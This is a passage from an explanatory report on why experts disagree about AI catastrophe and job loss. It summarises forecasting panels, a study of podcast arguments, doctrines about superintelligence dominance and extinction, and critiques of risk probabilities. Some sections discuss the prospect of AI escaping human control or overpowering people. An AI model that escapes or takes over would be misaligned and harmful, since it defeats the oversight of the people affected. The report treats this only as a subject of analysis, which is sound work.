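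They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change people's minds. Learning the answer to one of the best would be expected to close about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups, or 1 percentage point out of roughly 20. Both groups could therefore interpret the same events honestly for the rest of the decade and still disagree almost as much as before.

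The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Those outcomes are broader than the first question's, which explains part of the change. But many of the sceptics seem to have thought that AI could cause serious trouble, but that it would take longer. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect a long normal period and make no promises about what follows it.

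### How the two sides reason

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the same kind of disagreement without bringing participants together, by using language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each opinion down into the facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values behind it. The study then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and looked for where their arguments first diverged.

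| Where the arguments part | Debate about extinction | Debate about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1 percent | 37.8 percent |
| What will happen | 25.7 percent | 47.8 percent |
| What is true now | 19.0 percent | 7.5 percent |
| What is desirable | 11.1 percent | 6.7 percent |

Neither debate is mainly about values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether the gains will spread by themselves and what society owes the people who lose out.

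Disagreement about extinction is mainly about whether AI's makers can anticipate and control what they build, while disagreement about jobs is mainly about whether new work will replace old work as it has in the past. A person could easily think that the past is a poor guide to employment because machines can now do mental work, and also that good engineering will keep those machines obedient. Someone else could expect new work to appear as it has before but doubt that engineers can keep AI under control. This supports treating the augmentation claim and the dismissal claim as separate.

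People on opposite sides of the jobs debate often do not contradict each other. Opposing conclusions were incompatible in 82 percent of the pairs about extinction, but in only 37 percent of the pairs about jobs. For example, an optimist may say that AI will create new occupations and a pessimist that it will make inequality worse, and both may be right.

The study covers only guests whom one interviewer chose to invite, and about three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. More importantly for this report, Koçak and colleagues compared speakers within each debate, so their results do not show whether guests who were optimistic about jobs were also optimistic about extinction risk. Researchers could probably find out from the transcripts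 of guests who discussed both.

Amadori and colleagues sort experts by their conclusions about advanced AI. Besides the replacement doctrine, they identify a dominance doctrine, which holds that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to overpower everyone else, and an extinction doctrine, which holds that people will lose control of it. The dominance and extinction doctrines both expect rapid progress but disagree about whether the builders could control the result. The replacement doctrine expects slower progress and no upheaval on that scale.

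These categories depend mainly on how powerful people expect AI to become and whether they think people can control it, not on whether they expect workers to gain or lose. Unemployment is among the concerns of people who hold the replacement doctrine. But to someone who expects a superintelligence to conquer the world or end it, what happens to workers before then may seem minor. This is one plausible reason why researchers who study catastrophe and researchers who study wages seldom ask each other's questions. The categories are looser than they sound, and Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between them.

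### Whether the probabilities are worth having

Some critics think nobody should base policy on such numbers. In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Their objection applies equally to the sceptics' 0.12 percent and the concerned group's 20 percent.

Breakthrough Journal made a related complaint in November 2026, arguing that readers should examine the actual routes to disaster and the assumptions behind claims that seem precise and empirical. It also argued that extinction is the wrong standard. It cited a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few working warheads. Such a war might still kill billions, and a government that prepared only for extinction would ignore it.

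Forecasters have already partly addressed this second complaint. LEAP's catastrophe question concerns the death of 10 percent of humanity, but the panel also forecast much smaller events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause such an event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent.

The complaint about reliability is harder to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute says that it collects precise, falsifiable predictions so that people can eventually see whose were most accurate. This works for growth, employment and AI capabilities, but badly for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1 percent chance of happening next year, and another gives each a 1 percent chance. If the first is right, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them happens, and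 if the second is right, that chance is still 37 percent. So even 100 such questions might not show which forecaster was better. Forecasts of AI ending civilisation are harder still to test, because there are not 100 unrelated ways for it to happen.

Forecasters can still earn or lose trust on questions that are answered sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's predictions for a single year with what happened. In spring 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate rather than 50. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

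Experts also gave a model even odds of reaching 8 hours by 2030. Going from about 3 hours to 8 requires fewer than one and a half doublings, which would take about nine months at the slower of METR's two doubling rates for the 50 percent horizon. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but it would have to be severe for their forecast to be right.

AI researchers' longer-range forecasts have also moved earlier. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2061. Later surveys moved that date to 2059, then 2047, then 2042. Well-judged forecasts should move later about as often as earlier. Three moves in a row toward earlier dates would happen by chance about one time in eight, but together with the METR result they suggest that typical experts have underestimated how fast AI would progress. Kokotajlo's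 group, by contrast, has had to revise its dates in both directions.

This record is a reason to think LEAP's date of 2050 for AGI is more likely too late than too early. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because someone who correctly predicts how quickly AI improves can still be wrong about whether people can control it. The adversarial collaboration also found that even well-chosen near-term evidence should change opinions about catastrophe only slightly.

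Officials therefore cannot wait for forecasters to settle their disagreement. If a safeguard is worth funding only when the risk of existential catastrophe is above 1 percent, the concerned group would fund it and the sceptics would not, and averaging their estimates would not show who was right. The panels are more useful where the two groups agree. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both think a major harmful event is more likely than not by 2050, and the causes they named most often were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. On that basis, a government could start protecting its power grid and hospitals without deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.
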